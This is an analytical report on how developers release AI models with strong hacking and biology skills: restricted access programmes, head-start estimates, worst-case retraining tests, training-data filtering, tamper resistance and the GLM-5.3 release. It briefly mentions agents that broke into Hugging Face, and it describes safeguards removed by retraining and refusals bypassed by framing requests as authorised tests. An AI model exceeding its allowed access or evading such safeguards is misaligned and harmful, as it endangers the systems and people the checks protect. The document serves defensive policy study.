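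Glasswing had a failure of this general kind. A handful of people in a private online forum got into Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, according to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. According to Fortune (2026), the group used this person's access and guessed where the model was from information that hackers had earlier taken from Mercor, an AI training company. They had been using the model for two weeks when Bloomberg reported the access, though apparently not for attacks. Anthropic said it was investigating.

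Anthropic could at least close the route once it knew about it. But two weeks is enough time to find a flaw and write an attack, and the next group may intend harm. OpenAI now requires individual Daybreak users to log in with a physical security key, which makes a stolen password much less useful but doesn't stop an insider who has a key.

Honest users can cause trouble too, as OpenAI's researchers did with the agents that broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI therefore advises Daybreak customers to run the models in isolated environments, specify which systems the models may access, and have a second system review risky actions. For Tern's banks, this advice matters as much as the identity check.

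Defenders can also lose access to a hosted model when they need it. Glasswing's members lost access to Mythos 5 in June's forced withdrawal, three days after Anthropic offered it to them.

### Should a company choose who can defend themselves?

For two months after the April announcement, organisations lobbied Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), security companies with the model could find flaws and build products that their rivals might be unable to match. Restricted access also let Anthropic and OpenAI charge for models they considered too dangerous to sell openly. After the free credits ran out, Mythos Preview cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

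Nobody elected Anthropic to decide which country's water system should be tested first. An American company will naturally know and trust other American companies, and all eleven launch partners are based in the United States. A government elsewhere might reasonably think its own cybersecurity agency has a better claim to early access than a private bank in New York.

One reply is that the alternatives in April were worse. Releasing the model to everyone without safeguards would have helped attackers, and giving it to nobody would have wasted the head start. This justifies restricting the model, but not letting its developer choose who gets access.

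A better reply is that the benefits spread well beyond the members. When Mozilla repairs Firefox, everybody who installs the update is safer, wherever they live. This is a good argument for starting with widely used software. Such repairs do little for a national tax system or a railway whose code nobody else uses, so somebody with access to the model needs to examine that code directly.

Published criteria have since replaced some of the lobbying. But a rejected applicant can only reapply to the company that rejected it, and Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion. The early choices also still affect who has access, because existing Glasswing members moved into the highest of the three tiers when these began in October, while newcomers to that tier need a detailed review involving the US government.

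*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) suggested that a neutral "staged release board" choose who gets early access. One reason was that outside testers might otherwise fear losing their access if they published unflattering results. Anthropic itself suggested in April that an independent body might be the ideal place for work like Glasswing.

Instead, the US government has become more involved in the decision. OpenAI began its release of GPT-5.6 in June with a small group of partners, at the government's request, and told the government who they were (*GPT-5.6 Preview System Card*, 2026). Government involvement gives the decision some public authority, but only for Americans, and it can turn access to defensive tools into a diplomatic favour.

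In April the need for speed was a fair excuse for letting Anthropic choose who got access, since nobody could have set up an international board in a week. The excuse was much weaker by October, when the company was writing long-term rules. A modest first step would be an outside panel to hear appeals from rejected applicants, with some seats for people from other countries.

### How long does a head start last?

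Defenders' head start lasts until someone publishes a comparable model that anyone can run without safeguards. In July 2026, AISI estimated how long that takes by comparing open-weight models with earlier closed ones.

The institute used 70 short tasks that each test a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a website or working out what a program does without its source code. A technically minded beginner could manage the easiest 18, and the hardest 8 require at least ten years' experience. Each model got five attempts per task. GLM-5.2, the Z.AI model that Hugging Face used in its investigation, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months earlier.

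AISI also put the models into simulated company networks and told them to carry out a whole attack. The main simulation has 32 steps and about 20 computers, and a human expert would need around 20 hours to finish it. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Claude Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older, while DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse.

AISI estimated from these results that the gap was 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. The open models were also cheaper. A full run through a simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over $1 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

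These estimates come from a small number of models. The simulated networks had no staff trying to stop the attack and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the results are less informative about well-defended targets. AISI had fewer simulations than short tasks and considered the simulations weaker evidence. It also made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so they may be a little closer to the closed models than they look. All the comparisons were with closed models from before April, and a trend measured on ordinary improvements may not hold for a jump like Mythos Preview's.

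The first real test of these estimates came when Z.AI published the weights of GLM-5.3, a successor with strong hacking skills, 143 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. That is a little under five months, which is towards the short end of AISI's range and shorter than Anthropic expected in early June, when it predicted that many other companies would have models of this class in 6 to 12 months.

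The 143 days only approximate the head start. Some partners had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks before the announcement, while the organisations that joined in June had less than three months. If GLM-5.3 was weaker than Mythos Preview, defenders also had longer to prepare for the attacks that only the stronger model could carry out.

### Are five months enough?

The head start can be long enough for a company to repair its own software. Suppose one of Tern's banks finds a flaw on the first day, then spends two weeks confirming it, two weeks writing a repair and 45 days installing it everywhere. The bank finishes on day 73, with 70 days to spare.

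Now suppose the flaw is in an open-source program. Tern finds it on day 60, a reviewer gets to it 50 days later, and the maintainer needs two weeks to fix it, so the repair comes out on day 124. If users take 45 days to install the repair, many will still be exposed on day 143. In the meantime, the repair can help attackers, because they can compare the old code with the new to see where the flaw was.

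Anthropic's figures look more like the second case. When Garrity checked them in early September, about a week after Z.AI published GLM-5.3, Claude models had found 26,153 candidate flaws in open-source software, and the dashboard showed 421 fixes. Some candidates are not real flaws, and a published fix protects only people who install it.

Counting fixes doesn't measure how much harm the head start prevented, either. One repair to a browser with hundreds of millions of users may prevent more harm than a thousand repairs to programs that hardly anyone runs. In the earlier calculation, with a rival certain to release, waiting was the better choice only if repairs removed at least about 47% of the harm. Nobody has shown whether Glasswing came close to that level.

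*Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) predicted in April that the most likely result was a temporary advantage for well-resourced defenders. The record so far fits this prediction fairly well. Mozilla, Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks all used their head start, and Palo Alto Networks put out over five times as many patches as usual in one release. Organisations with the fewest staff had the most work left. Three security bodies said organisations were "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term by attackers using AI to move faster than defenders can patch, CyberScoop reports.

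Defenders can use the time for more than patching. A hospital that requires a second proof of identity at login, separates its networks and keeps good records of activity will be harder to steal from, even through a flaw that nobody has found yet. To take these measures, defenders don't need access to Mythos Preview, only the warning that Anthropic gave everyone on 7 April.

### Why biology may need longer

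A software company can send a fix to millions of computers overnight, but nothing comparable exists for a new virus. In its 2024 comment, OpenAI suggested giving operators of critical infrastructure early access to models to help them defend against AI-assisted hacking. For biological threats, it named measures that might have nothing to do with AI, such as checking orders for synthetic DNA and helping public health systems spot new outbreaks sooner. Laboratories, DNA suppliers and governments in many countries would have to put these measures in place, and early access to a model would speed up only a small part of the work.

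Early access could still help researchers find treatments. Anthropic's protein specialists estimated that Mythos 5 made parts of drug design about ten times faster. But a promising molecule then has to go through trials, manufacture and distribution, which take far longer than 143 days.

Useful skills are also hard to separate from dangerous ones. In one test, Mythos-class models predicted how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a harmless virus that doctors use to deliver gene therapy. They did better than specialised models, without any training for the task. Someone who wanted to cause harm could apply the same skill to a dangerous virus, which is partly why Fable 5's biology filters were so broad.

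AISI's figure of 4 to 7 months applies only to hacking, and the institute warns against applying it to other abilities. A developer with a model that is dangerous in biology therefore doesn't know how long it has. It would do better to tie wider access to a condition, such as the main DNA suppliers screening their orders, than to a date five months away. But meeting the condition might take years, and a rival might publish its own model's weights before then.

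## What preparation is possible before weights are published?

If Tern's developer publishes the weights, the only safeguards that go with them are those built into the model, and anyone who downloads it can try to remove them. Testing the version it plans to publish is therefore not enough. The developer has to judge the most dangerous model that other people could make from the weights, which doesn't exist yet. Tse and colleagues advise developers to estimate, before training starts, how much more dangerous a model would be without its safeguards than with them. They cite evidence that this gap widens as models get bigger. Large and small versions of Tern might both refuse to help a thief, but the large one would be far more useful to a thief who had removed its safeguards.

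### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers of earlier open-weight models had reported how often the finished model refused unsafe requests. A determined attacker would retrain the model first, so those refusal rates are weak evidence about the worst case.

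Testing only the finished model can understate what it could do after further training. One of OpenAI's own tests requires long written answers about biological threats, and human experts score roughly 20% on it. The model OpenAI planned to publish scored zero because it refused to answer, but a copy given further training scored higher than the experts.

The researchers trained one copy of gpt-oss only to stop refusing, which brought its refusals of unsafe requests close to zero with little loss of ability. They trained other copies to be as capable as possible in biology or hacking. OpenAI kept all these copies private. The researchers assumed a skilled attacker who could spend at least a million dollars on computing but could not have built a model like gpt-oss from scratch.

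OpenAI compared the results with those of three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, to see what publication would add to the abilities already available. It also compared the results with those of o3, a hosted model it had rated below its High threshold.

In biology, the retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on a test of practical know-how but did worse on OpenAI's other three tests. On four outside tests run with the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average. It was generally the strongest of the open models, though often by a small margin.

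The result least favourable to release came from a new test based on laboratory procedures that experts had used themselves and that were not available online. Both the original gpt-oss and the retrained copy clearly beat the other open models on it. A model can't pass such a test by recalling a web page, so this lead deserves more weight than a lead of a point or two on an older test. But OpenAI compared the retrained copy with rivals it had not retrained. Those rivals might also have improved with training, so the comparison probably exaggerated the difference.

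The retrained model scored below o3 on every hacking test. In simulated computer networks, all the models failed every time unless the testers gave them hints. Extra training in hacking barely helped, because most of the failures had little to do with hacking. The model managed its time badly, misused its tools and abandoned promising approaches too soon. Developers work hard to fix these faults for ordinary customers, so a later model could become much better at hacking without being trained to hack.

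OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two questions the company asked before release. The first was whether an attacker could retrain the model to reach High capability in biology and chemistry or in hacking. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that an attacker could not. The second was whether publishing the model would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. The company found that on most tests, at least one other open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues say these findings contributed to the decision to publish.

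They also warn that comparisons with other models can miss how small increases in risk add up. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, go further and call the comparison a moving target. They criticize OpenAI for judging the model by its own framework without outside oversight, and say that hundreds of versions with their safeguards removed appeared after the release.

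The complaint about oversight is fair, because although SecureBio helped with the tests, nobody outside OpenAI could have stopped the release. The stripped versions are weaker evidence against the decision, because OpenAI had assumed that people would make them and had tested for this. Özcan and colleagues add that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks and presented no comparable tests.

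A more basic weakness is that such a test measures only what the testers manage to achieve. OpenAI used a fairly small dataset and simple tools for its attack, and did not try to restore knowledge it had filtered out of the original training data. Attackers will also have years to work on the same weights, with better methods and cheaper computers. Tern's developer should therefore treat its own worst result as the least that attackers could achieve, and leave a wide margin between that result and any level it considers dangerous.

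### Which attacker?

The worst model someone could make from a given set of weights depends on who is making it. A student with a laptop and a government with a computing centre would get different results. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* proposes that developers describe the attacker before they begin testing, much as medical researchers register a trial's design before they see its results. The description covers six attributes, each with four or five levels.

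The table applies the six attributes to OpenAI's study.

| Attribute | What it covers | The attacker in OpenAI's study |
|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Skill with AI, from typing requests to inventing new methods | Able to retrain the weights, which is the fourth of five levels |
| Prior domain knowledge | What the attacker already knows about biology or hacking | Able to gather specialist data; no exact level |
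| Organisational capacity | Anything from one person to an institution of 100 or more | No size given |
| Operational infrastructure | Equipment and facilities the attacker already has | Good systems for training AI; no mention of a laboratory |
| Financial capacity | Money available to spend | $1 million to $10 million, the fourth of five levels |
| Time horizon | Anything from less than a day to more than six months | No time given |

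OpenAI estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional hacking challenge to solve 75% of them. Someone searching published code for flaws could make that many attempts, but an intruder trying to stay hidden in a company's network probably could not. Without a time limit or a description of the setting, a reader can't tell whether 367 attempts is reassuring.

The table also shows that the study involves two people, an attacker who retrains the model and a user who receives it. The attacker needs expertise and a large budget. But OpenAI's High threshold in biology concerns novices, and a novice can download a model that someone else has retrained. Tse and colleagues point out that, with open weights in general, a professional team can remove the safeguards once and republish the result for ordinary users. Tern's developer should fill in the table twice, once for the attacker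 and once for the user.

A completed profile can change the test. One of the taxonomy's examples is a lone microbiology graduate with access to a university laboratory, less than $1,000 and several months. This person already knows a good deal of biology, so testers should find out whether the model helps with planning and recruit experienced biologists to use it. Another example is a criminal gang of five with good technical skills, up to $1 million and no more than a week. The gang knows little about its target, so testers should measure how much faster it can learn with the model.

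Companies usually describe attackers much more vaguely. The taxonomy's survey covers the safety policies of twelve developers as of April 2026. Magic, an American company, specified a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. Others used terms such as "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" without defining them, and Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described no attacker. DeepSeek and MiniMax, which most need such descriptions because they publish weights, had largely not produced them.

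Under the taxonomy, an outside body would check that companies test against the attackers they describe, and would keep a public register of the profiles. Even a perfect profile doesn't show how many such people exist or how much risk a developer should accept. Profiles also go out of date, because retraining that costs $1 million this year may cost far less in a few years, when the gang could afford it.

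### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

If worst-case tests show that Tern is too dangerous to publish, the developer may wish it had kept Tern from learning the dangerous knowledge, because an attacker can't recover what a model never learned. Teaching a finished model to refuse leaves its knowledge in place, and an attacker only has to undo the refusals.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea by training several models from scratch. They wanted the models to lack knowledge related to biological weapons but otherwise remain normal. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, which is tiny by frontier standards; Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many.

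The researchers filtered the training text in two stages. A program first searched every document for words on a list and passed those that contained fewer than two of them, which was most of the documents. A small AI model then read the rest and decided which ones to remove. The second stage keeps the filter from removing an ordinary biology lesson because it mentions a pathogen. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model. They also tried a stricter version that skipped the second stage and removed every document the word search had caught, about 8% to 9% of the text.

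O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. After 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, the models still did poorly on questions about the dangerous subjects. They resisted more than ten times as much training as models given safeguards only at the end of training. The researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. Training on harmless text didn't bring the knowledge back either, although it quickly weakened the other safeguards they tested.

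This is the most promising result so far for publishing weights safely, but the protection is limited. The longest attacks took about 17 hours on two specialised chips, so an attacker could continue for much longer. O'Brien and colleagues think good training material would be harder to obtain than computing time. Their biology questions and texts came from a set of materials that cost other researchers more than $200,000 to produce, and dangerous material should be harder to assemble. That difficulty would stop the lone graduate with $1,000 but is unlikely to stop a government.

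The questions also measured factual knowledge, which is only part of what somebody would need to make a weapon. Multiple-choice tests can be poor measures even of that. On the original set of questions, always picking the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers removed the questions that models could guess and also tested the models in a second format.

Filtering fails more predictably when somebody gives the model the missing information. In another test, the researchers gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, as a search tool might, and the models answered well. Adding a second safeguard, which disrupts the model's internal processing of dangerous subjects, largely prevented this. But no combination of safeguards withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the passage.

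O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find the passage can read it without a model's help. This is a good answer if one passage contains everything the person needs, but a weaker one if the model can combine fifty papers that the person would not understand. Models also depend less on remembered facts as they get better at reasoning.

OpenAI got a less encouraging result with gpt-oss. It roughly halved the text from several biology collections in the training data, but the finished model still did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained without this reduction. The two results can both be right, because halving the training text on a subject is very different from removing all of it.

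Filtering may suit Tern even less. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise facts that appear in a small part of the training text. Finding software flaws depends heavily on general programming skill, which a developer could not remove without ruining the model for honest programmers. The developer could remove attack programs and hacking manuals, as Moonshot did with cyberattack material for Kimi K3.1 Pro, but a good programmer can work out a great deal without them.

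The developer also has to decide early whether to filter, because filtering happens before the main training, months before anyone can test the finished model. If a developer thinks it might ever publish the weights, it has to filter from the start or pay to train the model again. Tse and colleagues describe newer research on confining selected abilities to separate parts of a model, so that the developer could withhold those parts and publish the rest. One training run could then produce both a hosted Tern and a safer one to download, but researchers have shown this only at small scale.

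### Safeguards that survive retraining

Since most developers have already trained the models they want to publish, many researchers have tried to add hard-to-remove safeguards after training. Tamper resistance is how well such a safeguard withstands attempts to remove it.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) ran the same set of attacks on 21 small open-weight models, including five versions of Meta's Llama whose safeguards other researchers had strengthened. An attack counted only if the model kept most of its general ability, because a broken model is of little use to a criminal even if it complies with every request. All 21 models, including the strengthened ones, lost their safeguards to at least one attack.

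Earlier studies were often more optimistic. The inventors of a defence sometimes report that it survives thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile training. According to a review that Hossain and colleagues cite, the best defences last only several hundred steps when other researchers attack them. The inventors may have overestimated their defences in good faith, because they tried only a few attacks with fixed settings, whereas a real attacker would keep adjusting the settings until something worked.

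The same caution applies to the 10,000-step result in *Deep Ignorance*, because O'Brien and colleagues attacked their own models. However, they ran longer attacks than the earlier studies they reviewed, and they published the models so that others could attack them too. *TamperBench* doesn't resolve the question, because it mainly tests models that contain dangerous knowledge but are trained not to reveal it. For now, leaving that knowledge out of a model looks considerably more robust than training the model to withhold it.

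Methods for erasing knowledge from a finished model have mostly worked poorly. Tse and colleagues report that they tend to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and that very little further training can bring it back. O'Brien and colleagues instead added false biology to the training text. This was not convincingly better than filtering alone, and it often made the filtered models better at the questions they were supposed to fail.

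Weak safeguards are still worth including. Most people who download Tern won't want to retrain it for crime, and its refusals may stop a careless employee from doing something foolish. The developer can also supply a separate filter for businesses to attach to their own services, though an attacker would leave it off. Honest users need a warning that training Tern on a company's harmless documents can weaken its refusals, and they should repeat the safety tests afterward.

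A developer can reasonably expect these measures to reduce accidents and casual misuse. Lowering the worst-case result to account for them would be a mistake, because the attacker in that test has already removed them.

### The framework from Concordia AI and Z.AI

A developer with a worst-case result still has to decide whether the result is acceptable. Under the framework Tse and colleagues published in November 2026, the developer considers four things together. The table shows how these four things change when Tern moves from the developer's servers to a public download.

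| Dimension | Hosted Tern | Published Tern |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment environment: where and how people use the model | The developer chooses the tools and can see the requests | Any computer and any tools, with nobody watching |
| Threat source: who or what could cause harm | Mainly people who get past the account checks and filters | Everyone from ordinary users to governments, all at once |
| Enabling capability: what the model makes possible | What Tern can do with its safeguards working | The most that a well-equipped attacker could get from the weights |
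| Societal resilience: how well society can withstand and recover from harm | Hospitals and banks as they are today | The same, though defenders can also run Tern themselves |

The first three dimensions determine how much danger a release creates, and the fourth determines how much society can absorb. A model crosses the threshold when it creates more danger than society can absorb. The same version of Tern could therefore be too dangerous to publish in January but acceptable in December, if hospitals had repaired their systems in the meantime.

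This is also why thresholds should be lower for open weights. Suppose 1,000 criminals ask Tern for help with hacking, and the safeguards around the hosted version stop 98% of them, so only 20 get help. If the developer publishes the weights, all 1,000 can get it. If harm rises in proportion to the help criminals receive, the published model could give each criminal at most a fiftieth as much help without doing more harm than the hosted one.

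The framework then sorts models into three zones. A model is green if both it and the altered versions people might make pose broadly acceptable risk. The developer may publish a green model's weights with ordinary documentation and then monitor for problems as well as it can.

In the yellow zone, the risk is tolerable only with extra measures. The developer can host the model while deciding whether to publish the weights, give vetted researchers access, or let approved users download the weights. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages, giving it to selected security partners before publishing the weights.

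A developer does not release a model that crosses a red line until it has reassessed the model. If a model is found to cross a red line only after its weights are published, other people have to limit the damage.

The yellow zone combines options with very different risks. A developer can end a researcher's access to a hosted model, but an approved download can leak, as Meta's LLaMA did. Tern's developer would be wise to treat any download as publication unless it is willing to rely on every recipient's honesty and security.

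The framework also calls for the most thorough testing and outside audits when an open model exceeds the best closed models, and for lighter checks when it is well below them. This saves effort on harmless models, but as the best closed models improve, a model well below them can still be dangerous. A Tern far behind OpenAI's Astra could still be capable enough to attack a hospital. The amount of testing should depend on how dangerous the model is, regardless of what the leading company has just released.

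### A tiered alternative

*Beyond the Binary* proposes similar tiers of access. Most models could remain open. Above certain thresholds, a developer would let only vetted researchers download the weights, much as medical databases such as UK Biobank admit approved scientists. Others could work with the model in a closed environment without receiving the files. If no arrangement made a model safe, the developer would not release it.

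The two proposals differ mainly in who sets the thresholds. Tse and colleagues give developers a method for making the judgement. *Beyond the Binary* proposes that government AI safety institutes develop the thresholds and tests, with help from specialists in fields such as biology and chemical weapons, and with formal international standards as a later goal. If the institutes set the thresholds, a developer eager to publish would have less freedom to choose one that permits release.

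Neither proposal specifies exactly where the line is. Two honest reviewers could agree that a retrained Tern finds flaws 30% faster than any published model and that half the country's hospitals have weak defences, yet one could rate Tern green and the other yellow. They would know which four subjects to discuss, but Tse and colleagues give no number that would settle the disagreement. They recommend a "holistic judgment", say that thresholds for open weights may need to be lower without specifying how much, and take their red lines from a companion document.

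*Beyond the Binary* gives less guidance because it asks for "demonstrated safety", which clean test results cannot fully establish. A strict reading would keep every powerful model private, while a loose one would allow the release of any model that had passed some tests.

Enforcement is a bigger problem for both. Under the framework from Concordia AI and Z.AI, the developer's own staff decide, so Z.AI would be judging its own products. The framework does not settle who is responsible when somebody alters a published model to do harm. It describes the websites that host models as one of the main remaining points of control. A site such as Hugging Face could refuse to list a model that has not had a worst-case test, and the developer would lose some publicity. But the developer could put the files on its own site, and altered copies often lose the original restrictions when people upload them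 again.

*Beyond the Binary* acknowledges that existing efforts are voluntary and that one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. It contrasts Anthropic's strict safeguards for Claude Opus 4 with DeepSeek's open release of R1, which did better on general tests. Those tests measure little about weapons, so the comparison doesn't prove that R1 was as dangerous, but it does show that nobody was responsible for finding out. Safety institutes could take on that job, but their priorities differ between countries, and the proposal gives them no power to stop a release.

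Tern's developer could remove much of the vagueness without waiting for either problem to be solved. Before testing, it could announce that it will keep the weights private if a team of ten, with $2 million and six months, can get Tern to write working attacks for more than 5% of a fixed list of software flaws. People could dispute the figures, but the threshold would specify an attacker, a budget and a result, and it wouldn't change when a rival released something new. If the developer did publish the weights, anyone with enough money could repeat the test. It would be too late to recall a dangerous Tern, but the results would show whether to believe the developer next time.

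## What happened when models with strong hacking skills were published?

Two Chinese companies published models with strong hacking skills in the second half of 2026. Z.AI let selected security firms use GLM-5.3 for two weeks before it released the weights. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the later training of Kimi K3.1 Pro to make the published weights less useful to attackers. Tern's developer could do either or both.

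### Two weeks with GLM-5.3

Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, the company said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In the meantime, selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments.

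Baptista and Chen, who covered the launch for Reuters, report that Z.AI had built systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Of these three protections, a downloaded copy would include only the training.

Z.AI published the weights of GLM-5.3 on 28 August under the permissive MIT licence. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.AI's earlier, temporary restriction with the policies of OpenAI and Anthropic, which still make organisations register to use their best hacking models. Z.AI had acknowledged at the announcement that it could not control how people changed or used the model once it was published.

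Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly citing safety as its reason for delaying open weights, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026). Z.AI's delay did set a precedent, though Wagner is not a neutral judge because Concordia AI later wrote its release framework with Z.AI.

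Z.AI justified publishing the model by arguing that the world needs "an open shield" as well as open targets. Baptista and Chen report that the company presented the launch as a challenge to the restricted release of Mythos. It argued that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools too, not just a few companies with closed models.

Z.AI was right that Glasswing left out almost every small team, since Anthropic mostly chose members whose failure could affect more than 100 million people. Hugging Face had also just shown that a downloadable GLM model could help in an emergency. But Z.AI also offered to scan open-source maintainers' code with a GLM model if they asked, which did not depend on publishing anything.

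### Were two weeks enough?

On the day of the announcement, Z.AI opened a public ledger of 2,436 flaws that its models had found in 269 software projects. Some of the flaws were about 40 years old. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) lists Tsinghua and Nankai universities and several Chinese security companies, including Qi An Xin and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab, as partners in the tests.

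Reports differ on how serious the flaws were. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) gives 1,097 flaws of medium to high severity, while Axios describes more than 1,000 as critical or high. If Axios is right, the flaws are much more dangerous as a group.

Open-source maintainers had taken two weeks on average to patch the serious flaws that Anthropic reported. At that pace, a maintainer who learned of a flaw on 14 August would have finished the patch around the day Z.AI published the weights, and users would still have had to install it. Maintainers would have had more time to fix flaws that Z.AI had reported earlier.

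Commey's formula for head starts gives a similarly poor result. Under the assumptions that gave a six-month head start a 60% chance of success, a two-week head start has a chance of about 9%. Glasswing's members had been preparing since spring, so the shortness of the delay mattered most to organisations outside it, which Z.AI said it wanted to help.

A two-week delay can be more useful for testing than for repairs, if a bad result can stop the release. Z.AI announced the length of the delay before it had finished the tests, and it published on schedule. The evaluation may have been thorough, but a promised release date puts pressure on the people running it. The delay would have been a real decision point if Z.AI had stated what result would make it keep the weights private.

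### A large improvement from the same base

Z.AI's *GLM-5.3* (2026), the model's page on Hugging Face, explains that the model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that all the improvement came from post-training. In this stage, a developer takes a model that has already learned from a vast amount of text and trains it further, for example by letting it practise tasks. The page gives these results for hacking:

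| Test | What it measures | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Skill with known software flaws | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench | Progress towards a full attack on Chrome's JavaScript engine | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym, six-hour limit | Working attacks, out of 869 tasks | 39 | 130 | 247 | 293 |

eWeek attributes the Fable scores to Mythos 5, the version with fewer restrictions. Either way, GLM-5.3 led only on CyberGym, and only by a whisker. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) cautions that a CyberGym score does not measure the discovery of new flaws. When the benchmark's creators looked for those, 759 crashes produced only nine confirmed flaws that nobody had known about. On the two tests of writing attacks, GLM-5.3 was well behind the American models.

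Z.AI called the hacking skill "emergent" and wrote that it had developed faster than expected as post-training grew. Axios reports that the company deliberately trained the model to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. Both accounts can be true, since training can produce more of a skill than the company planned, but "emergent" makes the result sound more accidental than it was.

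Z.AI published the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June, according to CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Within two months, Z.AI had a model with the same base that solved more than three times as many ExploitGym tasks. Another organisation with enough money, expertise and practice tasks could have tried something similar with the published weights.

A worst-case test of GLM-5.2 that only removed its refusals would therefore have missed most of the danger. In 2025, OpenAI found that extra training in hacking barely improved gpt-oss, but GLM-5.3 shows why a developer should not assume the same of a newer model.

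### What outside testers found

In an assessment published on 17 September, CAISI rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far, about four months behind the American frontier (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). The comparison included American models that only vetted users could get, so the four-month gap understates how big a step GLM-5.3 was for criminals who could never have passed the vetting.

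Anthropic's researchers followed on 29 September with *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which compares GLM-5.3 directly with Mythos Preview. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference small enough to be chance.

That is a success rate of about 12%, far below the 54.4% that Z.AI reported on the same benchmark. The two figures are compatible because Z.AI's score includes partial progress, such as making the program crash, while Anthropic counted only complete attacks.

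On another of Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4% of 100 tasks. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* reports 6% for Mythos Preview and zero for Kimi K3. GLM-5.2, the older model, also scored zero.

In one of two experiments with human researchers, GLM-5.3 worked for a day with less than an hour of a researcher's attention. It found several previously unknown flaws in a browser and combined them into an attack that could read files on the computer of anyone who visited a malicious page. Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's maintainer.

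In the other, a researcher gave a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, public information about two known flaws, one of them recently disclosed in Chrome. The model combined them into a working attack in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention, for $20.40 at Z.AI's own prices. Attacks on known flaws pose little risk to anyone who has installed the latest updates, but many organisations take weeks to install them. An attacker could now try to build a working attack in that time for about $20.

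GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, and Tom's Hardware points out that running an altered copy at a useful speed would take enormous computing power. The Flash version, which wrote the $20.40 attack, is smaller.

### How the safeguards did

GLM-5.3 refused a plainly malicious request in Anthropic's simulated tests, but simple techniques bypassed the refusal in 64% to 100% of cases. Within days of the release, other developers published versions altered to remove refusals.

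The 64% comes from requests that the researchers presented as authorised security tests. Honest testers describe their work the same way, so a model that always refused such requests would be useless to the small teams Z.AI wants to help. OpenAI and Anthropic check users' identities before giving access to their restricted models, but nobody can do this for a downloaded copy.

The 100% comes from a copy whose refusals the researchers had removed. Fasano and colleagues report that none of their attacks succeeded against Claude models with safeguards, but the comparison is uneven because customers cannot alter Claude's weights or remove its filters. The test is a fair measure of what an attacker could get from each release, but it is little help in judging which company trained its model better to refuse.

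Anthropic competes with Z.AI and was preparing to go public when it issued this report. OpenAI, another competitor, had objected earlier. Its president, Greg Brockman, responded to the announcement on 17 August by warning about open-weight models with hacking skills close to the best available.

Z.AI has its own commercial interests, since a famous model brings in customers and a Bloomberg Intelligence analyst quoted by eWeek described the company's finances as "completely unsustainable". The strongest support for Anthropic's main finding is CAISI's assessment, which broadly agreed with it, although CAISI is part of the US government, which has its own rivalry with China. Z.AI's figures also support the finding, since they show skill at writing attacks more than doubling.

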